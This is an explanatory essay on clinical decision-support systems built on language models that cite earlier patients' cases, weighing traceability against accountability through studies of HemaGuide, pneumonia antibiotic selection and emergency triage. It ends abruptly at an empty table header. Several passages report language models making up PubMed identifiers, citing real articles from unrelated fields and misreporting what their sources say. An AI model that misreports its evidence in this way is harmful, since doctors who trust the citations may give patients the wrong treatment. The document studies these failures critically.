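# Citing Past Patients' Cases in Language-Model Clinical Advice, and Whether It Makes the Advice More Accountable

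## Past patients' cases as reasons for an AI recommendation

Clinical decision support is software that advises a doctor about a particular patient. Some newer systems use language models, the technology behind chatbots, and some of these search a store of earlier patients' records before recommending a treatment for the current patient. This store, called the case memory, also includes the decisions doctors made at the time. The system gives one of the earlier patients' records, called the cited case or precedent, as a reason for its recommendation.

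Some developers and safety specialists present citations as a way to make the advice more accountable. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support*, describe a prescribing assistant that can name the case behind each recommendation, and they list this among their design considerations "to support traceability and accountability". *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposed framework for the UK's National Health Service, argues more generally that linking each of a language model's outputs to its source gives an evidence trail for clinical accountability.

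Traceability differs from accountability. A recommendation is traceable if someone can follow recorded steps from it back to the sources that went into it. Someone is accountable if they must explain and justify their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A link to an old record provides traceability fairly directly, but it provides accountability only if many other conditions are met.

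### How a system comes to cite a patient

Developers train a large language model on enormous amounts of text, largely by having it predict the next word. Training adjusts billions of numbers that store whatever the model has learned about cancer or heart failure, but with no index of sources. A doctor who asks the model why it prefers one drug will get a fluent explanation, but nobody can simply look up which textbook or patient note the preference came from.

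Retrieval-augmented generation puts a search in front of the writing. The system first fetches documents that seem relevant, then gives them to the language model together with the question. For past patients, Garza and colleagues write the procedure in two lines:

C = Retrieve(P, D)

T = M(P, C)

P is the current patient's record, D is the case memory, and C is the set of a few cases that the search returns. The language model, M, writes a ranked list of treatments, T. Because C is a definite set of records, the system can attach a number to each record and print that number next to the advice.

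Different doctors describe similar patients in different words, so the search usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate model computes them so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. To compare two patients, the system typically takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the two point the same way and falls as they diverge. *PACE-RAG* (2026), a method for recommending drugs, sets its similarity threshold at 0.9 and takes at most seven earlier records for each query. The score measures how similar the texts are, so a high score doesn't establish that the patients are alike in ways that matter for treatment.

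A sample prompt from Garza and colleagues illustrates the whole procedure. The current patient is a 65-year-old man with osteoarthritis and chronic back pain. The search returns a 67-year-old with knee osteoarthritis and a 63-year-old with back pain, and both patients' records list acetaminophen, 650 mg every six hours as needed, as the recommended treatment. The model then recommends the same drug at the same dose and schedule. The precedents may have produced that answer, but acetaminophen is such a common painkiller that a model could easily have given the same answer without them.

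### An invented patient, and what else a system might cite

Cancer care suits such systems because hospitals already have records of expert decisions to draw on. They take difficult cases to a tumor board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment plan, and the boards' notes accumulate over the years. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes HemaGuide, a system that draws on more than 2,000 of these discussions as well as on guidelines and papers.

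The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. The current patient is 68 and has multiple myeloma, a cancer of the antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow. Doctors treat myeloma in successive lines of therapy, changing drugs when the disease comes back. This patient has relapsed twice, has already received lenalidomide and daratumumab, and also has heart failure. The system recommends a regimen based on a third drug, carfilzomib. It cites Case 1147 as its reason, a 66-year-old who had also relapsed twice after the same drugs and then received a carfilzomib-based regimen. Carfilzomib can cause or worsen heart failure. The citation doesn't include Case 1147's heart health or treatment outcome.

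If the system had cited a myeloma guideline instead, the doctor would have found a recommendation for a whole class of patients, based on the available published evidence. Clinical trials typically exclude people with several illnesses, as *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside* points out, so the resulting guidelines may not apply to someone with both myeloma and heart failure. That gap is much of the reason for looking at past patients. A cited research paper would have given results for a study group, along with methods the doctor could criticize.

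A published case report is more like Case 1147, since it too describes one person. But its authors chose that person, usually because the case was unusual, and wrote it up for outside readers. Case 1147 is a hospital's working record of a treatment decision, and a doctor elsewhere may have no right to see it. Much of the quantitative research on citations concerns guidelines and papers, and because of these differences, its findings apply to patient cases only where there is some argument that they should.

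Systems can also cite the current patient's own chart. *Agentic Clinical Reasoning over Longitudinal Myeloma Records* describes an agent that searches one myeloma patient's letters, radiology reports and lab values and answers a doctor's questions with inline citations. Such a citation can establish that the patient has heart failure, but it cannot supply a precedent for giving carfilzomib. *ARMED* (2026), a medication recommender, summarizes other patients' cases separately from the current patient's history.

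The language model may also have read about many myeloma patients during training. Those examples shaped its numbers, but it has no record number to print for them, and the doctor can't open them. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a system for emergency departments, is an intermediate case. It instructs a model to turn each consultation into a reusable lesson and "Keep the rule, drop the patient." A doctor can read the lesson but can't look up the patient it came from.

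### Stored cases before language models

Doctors have long reasoned from patients they remember. The University of Michigan's *AI-powered “smart patient retrieval” could transform tumor board decision-making* gives "I had a similar patient who…" as the familiar opening. Attempts to do this by computer go back at least to 1972, when clinicians at Veterans Administration hospitals reported an electronic "library of clinical experience" of 678 people with lung cancer, according to *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside*. They used it to estimate new patients' prognoses. A 1975 registry did the same for heart disease with more than 3,000 patients.

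In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers turned to programs that reasoned from individual past cases. Janet Kolodner's 1986 report on the Georgia Institute of Technology project *Extracting Information from Experience* described case-based reasoning as applying the results of previous cases to new problems. Her group's program SHRINK, which grew out of work with a psychiatrist, could tell several mood disorders apart in some "easy" cases. One method it used was to retrieve an earlier patient's case and focus on the symptoms that had mattered for that diagnosis. Later programs dealt with shortness of breath (MEDIC), hearing disorders (PROTOS) and heart failure (CASEY).

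CASEY is the most instructive of these because it checked whether a matched case's explanation applied to the new patient. Koton (1988), in *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning*, explains that the program looked for a similar patient in its case memory, then examined every difference between the two patients against a causal model of the heart and circulation. In her worked example, the electrocardiogram of a stored patient, "Mary", showed a strain pattern, which supported the conclusion that the wall of her left ventricle had thickened. The new patient, "Oprah", had no strain pattern, but CASEY searched the model for other signs of the same condition and found two of them in her. It therefore kept the conclusion and replaced the evidence for it. If a difference had undermined the explanation, the program would have discarded Mary's case and worked out Oprah's from the causal model.

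Koton added this step because two patients can share many features and still have one critical difference that invalidates the match. She wrote that a program without a causal model transfers the old solution and "hopes for the best". Koton (1988) reported in *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations* that, even with this check, the method reached the same solution with about a hundredth of the effort on average.

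In *Medical applications in case-based reasoning*, Holt, Bichindaritz and colleagues (2006) counted more than 250 papers in the field but only a few systems in clinical use. They also identified adaptation, which means fitting an old solution to a new case, as an unsolved problem.

Meanwhile, hospitals were moving their records onto computers, and the older idea of searching for groups of similar patients came back. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford (2011) described a 13-year-old girl with lupus and severe inflammation of the kidneys and pancreas. Her doctor, Jennifer Frankovich, feared a blood clot, but anticlotting drugs would raise the risk of bleeding. Colleagues thought the girl probably didn't need them but had little evidence. Frankovich spent four hours searching the records of 98 children with lupus whom the hospital had treated. Ten had developed clots, and the risk was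 much higher in those with kidney and pancreatic inflammation. The girl received an anticlotting drug within a day of admission and recovered, but her recovery doesn't show that she would have had a clot without it.

Stanford later piloted a consultation service along these lines. In *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who asked whether a mildly raised blood level of certain antibody fragments predicts cancer. The team compared 760 patients who had the raised level with 1,012 who did not, and found that those with the raised level developed blood cancers sooner or more often. The result held when they matched patients on age, sex, earlier diagnoses and other recorded characteristics. Doctors who use the service receive a report with the analysis, a clinical interpretation and its limitations.

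Language-model systems that cite past cases borrow from both traditions. Like CASEY, they show the doctor an individual patient, and they can draw on thousands of ordinary hospital records. But they can lack the checks that each tradition applied to its evidence. In Garza and colleagues' design, the program adds the retrieved cases to the current patient's record and passes everything to the model, with optional filtering by diagnosis, date or drug class. The design has no separate step for testing the differences between patients, or for comparing those who received a drug with similar patients who received something else, so that work is left to the language model or the doctor.

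### The argument in seven premises

The seven premises below are a reconstruction of what is needed to claim that citing Case 1147 makes someone more accountable for the carfilzomib recommendation. Defenders of the claim do not necessarily put it this way.

1. The citation reports a real case correctly. There was a patient behind number 1147, aged 66, with that relapse and those prior drugs, who received that regimen.
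2. The case influenced the advice. The system did not settle on carfilzomib first and attach a suitable patient afterwards.
3. The two patients are alike in what matters, which here surely includes the heart.
4. The earlier decision is evidence for the treatment. The fact that doctors once chose carfilzomib for Case 1147 is some reason to think it a good choice now.
5. The clinician can open the record and read more than the line on the screen.
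6. Checking it improves decisions. Doctors who look at Case 1147 accept good advice and reject bad advice more often than doctors who don't.
7. Someone can be held to answer by means of it. If the treatment goes wrong, the citation helps a patient, a hospital or a court to demand an explanation from a particular person or institution.

A case cited by a medical assistant may not describe a real patient. *MED-COPILOT* (2026), an assistant that retrieves similar patients, searches 36,000 cases, half of them generated by a simulator. A cited case also may not have influenced the recommendation. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested models outside medicine, on approving requests under written rules. Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes of closely similar precedents, while two others, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no detectable tendency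 to do so.

Even researchers who favor patient retrieval are cautious about similarity and evidence. The University of Michigan account warns that similarity inside an AI model does not automatically mean clinical relevance, and that past outcomes reflect ordinary treatment patterns rather than controlled experiments. Garza and colleagues' own evaluation shows how easily a designer can assume that a precedent is evidence. They scored a recommendation as clinically consistent if it matched what the doctor had actually prescribed, or if a sufficiently similar retrieved patient had received the same treatment. Exact matches made up 61 percent, and the precedent rule raised the figure to 82 percent, so about a fifth of all the recommendations passed only because a similar earlier patient had received the same treatment.

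The argument does not depend equally on all seven. If Case 1147 does not exist, the citation is false. If it exists but did not influence the advice, a doctor who studies it is not examining what caused the advice. It is less clear that the argument fails if the case is weak evidence. A doctor who sees that the only stated reason for carfilzomib is one earlier patient has better grounds for challenging the recommendation than if the system had given no reason. So someone can doubt that precedents are good evidence and still defend citing them on the grounds that it exposes bad reasons. That defense relies more on the doctor, who must be able to open the record and must notice what is wrong with it.

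## How systems store, retrieve and cite past cases

To cite Case 1147, a system has to convert that patient's notes into a searchable form and later turn the search results into advice. Each conversion can lose or add information, so what the language model receives about Case 1147 may differ from what the hospital wrote down. HemaGuide, the blood-cancer system from Heidelberg, is a useful example because Zoller and colleagues describe its conversions in detail.

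### Building the case memory

The tumor board discussions in HemaGuide's case memory all come from one university hospital and date from 2024 and 2025. More than half concern myeloma and related diseases. The developers weighted the collection toward situations where doctors most need a board's advice, and 665 of the discussions concern cancers that had come back or resisted treatment.

The system starts with the Word documents that doctors write for board meetings. A language model identifies the type of blood cancer, then sorts the text into nine fields, including the clinical history and the diagnosis. It also lists the patient's previous treatments in a standard format. The system then uses fixed rules to calculate a risk rating from the genetic findings, because the rating in the notes may be missing or out of date.

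Next, a language model rewrites the case in three steps. It expands the doctors' question to the board into a fuller statement of the problem, with the relevant history, other illnesses and the patient's preferences. It labels the type of discussion, such as a first diagnosis or a relapse. Finally, it writes out the reasoning behind the board's documented decision. The developers added these steps because the smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers have trouble finding the important facts in long notes. A short question paired with a decision is easier for them to use.

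The last of these steps makes the case harder to trace. If Case 1147's board wrote only "carfilzomib-based regimen", the model might add that the board chose it because the disease no longer responded to lenalidomide and daratumumab. That is plausible, but the board may have had another reason, such as the patient's wish to avoid a particular side effect. Once the model's explanation is in the case memory, a reader can't tell it apart from the board's own reasoning without checking the original document. The article's text doesn't mention any check of these explanations against what the boards had discussed.

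HemaGuide then computes separate embeddings for different parts of the case, such as the history, the diagnosis and the expanded question. It stores each embedding with an anonymous case number and the location of the source file, so the embedding can be traced back to the original document unless the file has been moved.

### Searching for similar patients

When a doctor submits a current patient's documents, HemaGuide processes them in much the same way and then chooses one of three modes. In guideline mode, a language model follows a treatment flowchart for the disease and lists the branches it took. Molecular mode is for patients whose tumors have had genetic testing. It grades each mutation by how likely it is to drive the cancer, searches for relevant papers, and looks for stored cases of patients with matching genes. Advanced mode is for cases that the guidelines don't settle, and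 it relies most heavily on past cases.

If a case includes genetic data, the system sends it straight to molecular mode. Otherwise, a language model chooses the mode. The invented myeloma patient, with two relapses and heart failure, would probably go to advanced mode. A newly diagnosed patient with a standard risk profile would probably go to guideline mode and get a recommendation that isn't based on any past case.

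Advanced mode compares the current patient with the stored ones by cosine similarity. For two embeddings, a and b, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. HemaGuide's embeddings contain 768 numbers, or up to 3,072 with a larger model, but three are enough for an example. Let the current patient be (2, 1, 2), Case 1147 be (2, 2, 1) and some other stored patient be (2, −2, 1). All three embeddings have length 3, so the scores are:

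Current patient and Case 1147: (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

Current patient and the other patient: (4 − 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

HemaGuide's default threshold is 0.7, so it would keep Case 1147 and drop the other patient. Zoller and colleagues chose that value by trying it on their own case memory and acknowledge they haven't formally calibrated it.

The case memory stores embeddings for several parts of each case, but the search uses only the one for the clinical history, which worked best. The search normally covers only patients with the same category of blood cancer. By default it retrieves up to six candidates, and a language model told to act as an expert in medical similarity picks the three whose previous treatments are closest to the current patient's. The current patient's heart failure can affect the first search through the wording of the history, but the final selection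 focuses on treatments. Two hematologists rated the top matches as similar and useful on the team's own ten-point scale.

When HemaGuide finds no sufficiently similar case and no relevant literature, it answers from the language model's general knowledge and labels the answer as unsupported by retrieved evidence. The label shows a doctor that the system found no close precedent, which a system that always returned its nearest match would hide.

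### From three cases to one recommendation

A language model then reranks the retrieved cases and paper abstracts and selects the most promising. Another call to the model summarizes them, with instructions to find patterns across the similar cases, such as treatments that doctors repeatedly chose and the outcomes that followed, but not to decide on a treatment yet. The final call receives the current patient's record, the guideline flowchart, and separate summaries of the similar cases and the literature. It returns a decision in the format a tumor board would use, with its reasons.

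The final call therefore receives a summary of what a model found useful in Case 1147 and the other cases, not the cases themselves. If all three patients received carfilzomib and one developed heart trouble, the summary might mention only the shared treatment. A model has already extracted Case 1147's notes, enriched them and summarized the result, so the advice would cite a source whose contents had been rewritten three times before reaching the final call.

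HemaGuide's log records when the system used each tool and with what inputs, and lists the retrieved cases with their similarity scores and the sections that matched. An investigator could use it to establish that the search returned Case 1147 with a score of, say, 0.89. Zoller and colleagues also say that the design documents all intermediate results, which should let the investigator compare the summary with the stored case. These records matter because the final call includes a small amount of deliberate randomness, so a second run might not reproduce the advice. But a log of the final call's inputs can't establish whether the model would have recommended carfilzomib without the precedents.

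### How often HemaGuide agrees with tumor boards

The largest test used 555 past cases from Munich University Hospital. The researchers had excluded 150 others, mostly because the documents lacked diagnostic information or contained only imaging. Two hematologists compared each recommendation with what the Munich board had decided and gave it up to ten points: four for the drugs, two for the aim of treatment, and four for fitting the dose and risks to the patient. A score of eight or more counted as concordant, and 454 recommendations (81.8 percent) scored that high.

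Under this rule, a recommendation can lose half the points for dosing and risk and still pass. For the invented patient, advice that named the same drug as the board and had the same aim could count as concordant even if it gave too little weight to the heart. Zoller and colleagues also break down the Munich result by disease rather than by mode, so readers can't tell how many of the successful recommendations drew on past patients.

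The team then ran a silent trial at Heidelberg for one month. HemaGuide produced a recommendation the day before each board meeting, and the board decided without seeing it. Of 92 consecutive cases, 64 met the inclusion criteria, and HemaGuide's recommendation matched the board's decision in 53 of those (82.8 percent). With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 90 percent. For its evaluations, the team removed the current patient's documents from the search, since HemaGuide could otherwise have found the board's decision in them.

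On average across the tests, about half of the disagreements with the board were over regimens that still followed guidelines. Others were more worrying and included undertreatment and missed contraindications (reasons not to give a drug). In 2 of 664 cases, HemaGuide invented a drug, a clinical fact or part of a treatment history. This low rate is reassuring about the recommendations, but it doesn't measure whether the summaries of past cases were faithful to the original notes.

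To find out which components mattered, Zoller and colleagues ran 15 cases through 11 versions of the system. Five cases could be settled with guidelines, five were complex and five included genetic data. Two hematologists scored all 165 recommendations without knowing which version had produced them. Recommendations from the language model alone agreed with the board's in none of the 15 cases, and those from the full system agreed in 13. The language model's score of zero depends partly on the scoring method. In a separate test with a different scale, resident doctors judged a language model without HemaGuide correct in a median of 3.5 to 7.5 of 15 cases, depending on the disease.

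Only the five complex cases bear on precedents. The system agreed with the board in one of them (20 percent) when it had guideline flowcharts alone, and in four (80 percent) when it also had past cases, literature and the enrichment steps. The difference is only three patients, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of the past cases because the better version added several components at once. One of the 11 versions had only the case memory, but the article's text doesn't give its score. Zoller and colleagues say only that no single component was sufficient across all three types of case.

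Even perfect concordance wouldn't show that patients did better. Boards at different hospitals disagree, and Zoller and colleagues acknowledge that few data link boards' recommendations to patients' long-term results. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a board that made its decisions for 17 cancer patients before looking at two language models' recommendations. In one case, a model drew attention to a follow-up examination that nobody had yet performed, which substantially improved the board's recommendation. Scoring the model only on agreement with the original decision would have counted this useful advice against it.

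Concordance with a board's decisions is an especially weak test of benefit when the system retrieves that same board's past decisions. In the silent trial, the precedents and the reference decisions both came from Heidelberg, so a local habit could have produced agreement whether or not it helped patients. The Munich test is less exposed to this problem, although the Heidelberg and Munich hospitals are both large German hospitals with similar access to treatments. According to the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) announcement *New AI System Provides Treatment Recommendations for Complex Blood Cancers*, the team is preparing a clinical trial to find out whether HemaGuide improves care and long-term outcomes.

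### Antibiotics for pneumonia

In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the records of 331 people with pneumonia at two hospitals in Beijing. In their system, a language model summarizes each past patient's admission note and laboratory results, grading the laboratory findings on four levels from normal to severe. The system then finds the five most similar patients by cosine similarity and gives the final model their cases and the antibiotics they received. HemaGuide's final model receives a joint summary instead of individual cases.

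The model also receives rules that doctors wrote, such as when poor kidney function requires a different dose, and facts from treatment guidelines. Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of these three sources on 70 patients from the first hospital. Two respiratory doctors had reviewed each patient's chart and settled on a reference regimen, starting from the hospital's actual orders.

The score, called F1, combines the share of recommended drugs that were in the reference regimen with the share of drugs in the regimen that the system recommended. A perfect score is 1. The stricter test in the right-hand column also required the dose, frequency and route to match.

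| Information added to the language model | Drug choice | Drug and dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Past cases | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Guidelines | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Doctors' rules | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Guidelines and rules | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Past cases and guidelines | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Past cases and rules | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.81 | 0.75 |

On their own, past cases helped about as much as guidelines and less than the doctors' rules. But removing the cases from the full system reduced performance more than removing either of the other sources, particularly when the dose also had to match. The sample is small, and the 95 percent confidence intervals with and without past cases overlap.

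These results are evidence that the retrieved cases affected the advice, but they don't show why the cases helped. The five patients may have resembled the current one in ways that mattered for treatment, or any five prescriptions from the same hospital might have shown the model which drugs and doses doctors there usually choose. Retrieving five patients at random instead would help to separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

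On 98 patients from the second hospital, the score for drug choice was higher still, at 0.86, compared with 0.42 for the language model alone. Prescribing was less varied there, and one class of antibiotics, the quinolones, made up 72 percent of prescriptions, compared with 53 percent in the first hospital's test group. Zhang and colleagues think this may partly explain the higher score.

Respiratory doctors also reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged 43 to be safe but not the best choice, and two to be potentially unsafe. In those two cases, the system gave too little weight to the patient's liver or kidney function, even though its inputs included those test results and its rules covered them. Recommending carfilzomib without accounting for a patient's heart failure would be a similar mistake.

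### Urgency in the emergency department

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) applies case retrieval to deciding how soon a new arrival at an emergency department needs to see a doctor. Nurses in Hong Kong's public hospitals assign each patient one of five categories. Patients in category 1 need immediate treatment, and the target for category 5 is three hours.

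The case memory contains 3,000 visits to one hospital. For each visit, it stores what the nurse recorded on arrival and the triage category assigned, but not later tests, diagnoses or outcomes. A precedent can show that a nurse put a similar patient in category 3, but not whether that patient got worse while waiting. The researchers didn't review the stored categories, and they acknowledge that some may be wrong. They cite a large American study that found incorrect triage in 32 percent of visits, under a different five-level system.

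The system first summarizes the new patient's notes and selects up to two relevant sections of the triage guideline. It then predicts which medical specialty the patient will need, narrows the stored cases by specialty and age group, and searches the remaining cases for similar ones. The final prompt has the language model assign three provisional categories, one based on the general definitions of urgency, one on the guideline sections and one on the past cases. The model then chooses one category and explains which source influenced its choice most.

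Keeping the provisional answers separate lets a reader see when they conflict, for example when the guideline points to category 2 and the precedents to category 3, and ask why one prevailed. Zoller and colleagues describe no comparable step in HemaGuide's final call. Even so, the triage model's own account of what carried the most weight may not describe how it reached the answer.

Wong and Wong tested the system on 236 visits, for which senior nurses had agreed on the correct category. It chose that exact category 80 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the same language model without retrieval. They also calculated weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large errors more than small ones. It was 0.90 for the system, 0.80 for the model without retrieval, and 0.89 between two senior nurses.

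The full system performed best, followed by a version that retrieved only past cases and then one that retrieved only guidelines. Past cases helped most in categories 3 and 4, where patients are harder to tell apart, and guidelines helped most with the critically ill patients in category 1. Agreement also improved as the case memory grew from 1,000 to 3,000 visits. Under a strict statistical comparison, however, only the full system clearly outperformed the model without retrieval.

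Retrieval made the model more selective about which patients it rated as most urgent. The senior nurses had placed 46 patients in the two most urgent categories. Without retrieval, the model put all 46 there, along with 40 patients who didn't belong. With retrieval, it wrongly included only 13 but missed three of the 46. That loss was too small to be statistically reliable, but a delay could be most dangerous for patients in these categories.

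Besides measuring agreement with experts, the researchers checked what happened to 226 patients after triage. Of these, 130 had needed hospital admission or substantial acute treatment, or had become critically ill. The full system had put 124 of them in the three most urgent categories, compared with 122 for the model without retrieval and 117 for the nurses who originally saw them. Of the 96 patients with milder courses, the full system had correctly put 77 in the two least urgent categories, about the same as the nurses (78) and more than the model without retrieval (66). Retrieval therefore helped mainly in recognizing patients who could wait. These figures are closer to what matters for patients than agreement with experts is, but nobody acted on the system's advice, so they can't show that anyone received better or faster care.

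### What the clinician sees

HemaGuide's graphical interface shows the recommendation and the reasons for it. It is unclear from the article's text whether the interface identifies individual past cases or lets a doctor open the original documents, though the stored case numbers and file locations would make both possible. Resident doctors rated HemaGuide's explanations highly for transparency, but they were judging how clear and understandable the reasoning was, so their ratings don't show whether the explanations described past patients accurately.

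Zhang and colleagues say their pneumonia system gives doctors traceable evidence and tells them which rules applied, but they don't describe a screen where doctors would see this. The system links each fact it takes from guidelines to its source paragraph. The researchers removed past patients' medical record numbers before the analysis, so a doctor who learned that a similar patient had received a quinolone could not use the number to find that patient's chart. Doctors who reviewed 50 recommendations gave the evidence the top mark for relevance in 44 of them and a partial mark in the other six. They were rating how well the evidence suited the patient, not whether it affected the advice.

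Wong and Wong propose to show the reasoning only when it might change a decision. A nurse would triage the patient as usual while the system worked in the background. If the system's category differed from the nurse's in a way that affected safety, a senior nurse would receive an alert with an explanation and could raise the patient's priority. This would avoid burdening staff with thousands of explanations, but most precedents would go unread. If the nurse and the system made the same mistake, no alert would be sent, so nobody would have a reason to look at the cases behind it. Wong and Wong haven't yet tried this arrangement in practice.

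MED-COPILOT's case memory mixes real patients with simulated ones. The display must tell doctors which kind each case is, because only a real patient's record can show what happened when someone received a treatment.

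## Whether the citation reports the past case correctly

A doctor who reads "Case 1147" will assume that the hospital treated this patient and that the record says what the system reports. The citation is correct if both assumptions hold, although the case may still be a poor reason for the treatment. The most obvious error is presenting a simulated patient as a real one, but a citation can also misreport a real patient's record.

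Suppose the system recommends carfilzomib at 56 mg per square meter of body surface, twice a week, and gives Case 1147 as its reason. The language model may have made up the case number. It may also have swapped two digits and sent the doctor to Case 1174, the record of a patient with lymphoma. A tumor board can discuss the same patient several times, so the number could also lead to the wrong meeting, such as one held before the patient's second relapse.

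The system can cite the right record and still misreport it. If the board wrote that carfilzomib was an option once a cardiologist had examined the patient, reporting that "the board recommended carfilzomib" leaves out the condition that matters most for someone with heart failure.

An accurate report can also cover only part of the advice. Suppose the system quotes the line "Recommendation: carfilzomib-based regimen" from the record. The quotation supports the drug but gives no dose. The doctor could easily assume the dose also came from Case 1147, when the model supplied it from its training.

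*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, draws similar distinctions for medical sources in general. It argues that a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

### Real identifiers for the wrong articles

The best evidence on wrong records comes from research papers. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave language models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. They then looked up every PubMed identifier in the answers. Each identifier is the number of one article in PubMed, a large database of biomedical articles.

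Four models answered from memory without being told to cite anything. Together they gave two identifiers, both for articles in unrelated fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave 89 references by author and year, such as "Wolfe et al., 2016", but a PubMed search for that example returns more than 600 results.

The researchers then told three models to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different identifiers, of which 88 (15.3 percent) led to relevant articles and 34 didn't exist. The other 455 belonged to real articles in unrelated fields. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3, 11.8 and 10.4 percent of the identifiers led to relevant articles.

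These percentages are approximate, because the researchers counted an article as relevant if its title contained one of 30 terms for nerve and muscle diseases. This test could exclude a useful article with an unusual title and include an article on the right disease that contradicted the claim. Most of the 455 would probably still fail a more careful check.

Ahmed and colleagues consider this worse than citing nothing, since a doctor who spot-checks an identifier will find a real article and may not notice that it concerns another disease. A hospital's case memory could have the same problem more severely. If a hospital numbers 2,000 cases consecutively, a model that makes up "Case 1147" will point to a real patient, as will any other number from 1 to 2,000. Confirming that the record exists would catch almost no made-up citations, so someone has to compare its contents with what the system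 reported.

A second language model can't make that comparison from the answer alone. Ahmed and colleagues had three models rate how verifiable answers were on a five-point scale. Answers from memory averaged 4.34, and answers from the researchers' own system, which had real citations, averaged 4.59. These ratings reflected how well referenced the text looked. When the researchers gave the models the results of PubMed lookups, the average for answers from memory fell to 1.38, and the average for the system's answers was 4.65.

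### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

A system that retrieves its sources can avoid most of these failures. The software can check each case number against the list of records it fetched and reject any that isn't there. It can also print the number directly instead of leaving that to the model.

Ahmed and colleagues' system stores facts, mostly extracted from PubMed abstracts, with the identifier of the article each came from. Its answers cited 203 identifiers, all of which led to articles in the right field. When the same language model instead received plain-text passages from largely the same sources, it produced no verifiable citations. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceability requires their structured network of facts and that access to the documents isn't enough. But the plain-text passages came without identifiers, so the model had none to copy. A fairer test would have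 labeled each passage with its source.

The comparison does show why a label needs to stay with its text. If HemaGuide's joint summary of past cases doesn't keep each case number with the right details, the final model has no reliable way to match patients to the drugs they received.

Retrieval does less to prevent misreporting. The model still writes each sentence word by word, and it can mix what it has just read with what it learned in training, or merge two retrieved cases into one. Software can check a case number against a list, but a person or another model has to interpret both the sentence and the record to check whether one follows from the other. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that answers written from retrieved sources can still contain false statements, and that readers have trouble tracing those answers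 fact by fact.

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, put 150 standardized prompts to OpenEvidence, a medical search tool popular with American doctors, and examined all 4,979 references in the answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They didn't test whether the references supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, reports that the tool avoided fabricated citations but made interpretation errors even when its citations were accurate.

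Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found errors of this sort in advice about medicines. According to the UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), OpenEvidence made dosing errors for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that didn't apply to the question. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note by Wisconsin medical librarians, praises the study for examining how the tool summarizes its sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked. These examples can't show how often such errors occur, but a check for fabricated references would miss errors of this kind.

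Ahmed and colleagues, whose system had a perfect record on identifiers, also tested whether the cited articles supported its claims. They took 200 pairs of a claim and its cited article and had GPT-4.1 compare each claim with the article's abstract. The abstract directly supported the claim in 53 percent of pairs, was on topic but didn't state the claim in another 46 percent, and contradicted it in two pairs. One of those two articles gave a figure of 4.2 percent where the system had written 6 percent. The headline result of 99 percent "claim-support agreement" therefore counts every claim that the abstract didn't contradict. Some of the claims that the abstract didn't state may be supported by the full article, which GPT-4.1 didn't see.

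### How much of a claim the quotation supports

Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automated audit, SourceCheckup, to look at the same problem in answers that cite web pages. Its main result, according to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was that half or more of the responses to medical questions were not fully supported by their cited sources, as judged by a language model. Ahmed and colleagues give the range as 50 to 90 percent. A response counts as not fully supported if even one of its statements lacks support, so the share of unsupported statements could be much lower.

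Zhang, Chen and their colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked models to put an exact quotation after each claim, so that doctors could check the claim without searching a long document for the relevant line. The researchers then measured how often the quotations were good enough for this.

The test used four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each of 74 subsections, a language model wrote one factual question, one about an individual patient, and one about discussing the options with a patient. One model then chose the relevant guideline sections for each of the 222 questions. All 14 models received those same sections, so differences between them come from how they wrote and quoted. Each model was told to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short quotation copied word for word after each claim.

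The researchers passed the answers through a series of checks that they call the claim funnel:

1. Claim. The sentence makes at least one clinical statement that a reader could check.
2. Covered. A citation follows the sentence. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Verbatim. At least one of the quotations appears in the cited section. Differences in formatting don't matter, and the model may leave out words in the middle if it marks the gap.
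4. Fully supported. The quotations establish every point in the sentence. A language model judges this from the question, the sentence and the quotations alone.

The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage. The last column also counts claims for which a later search found the missing evidence in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Covered | Verbatim | Fully supported | After search |
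| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
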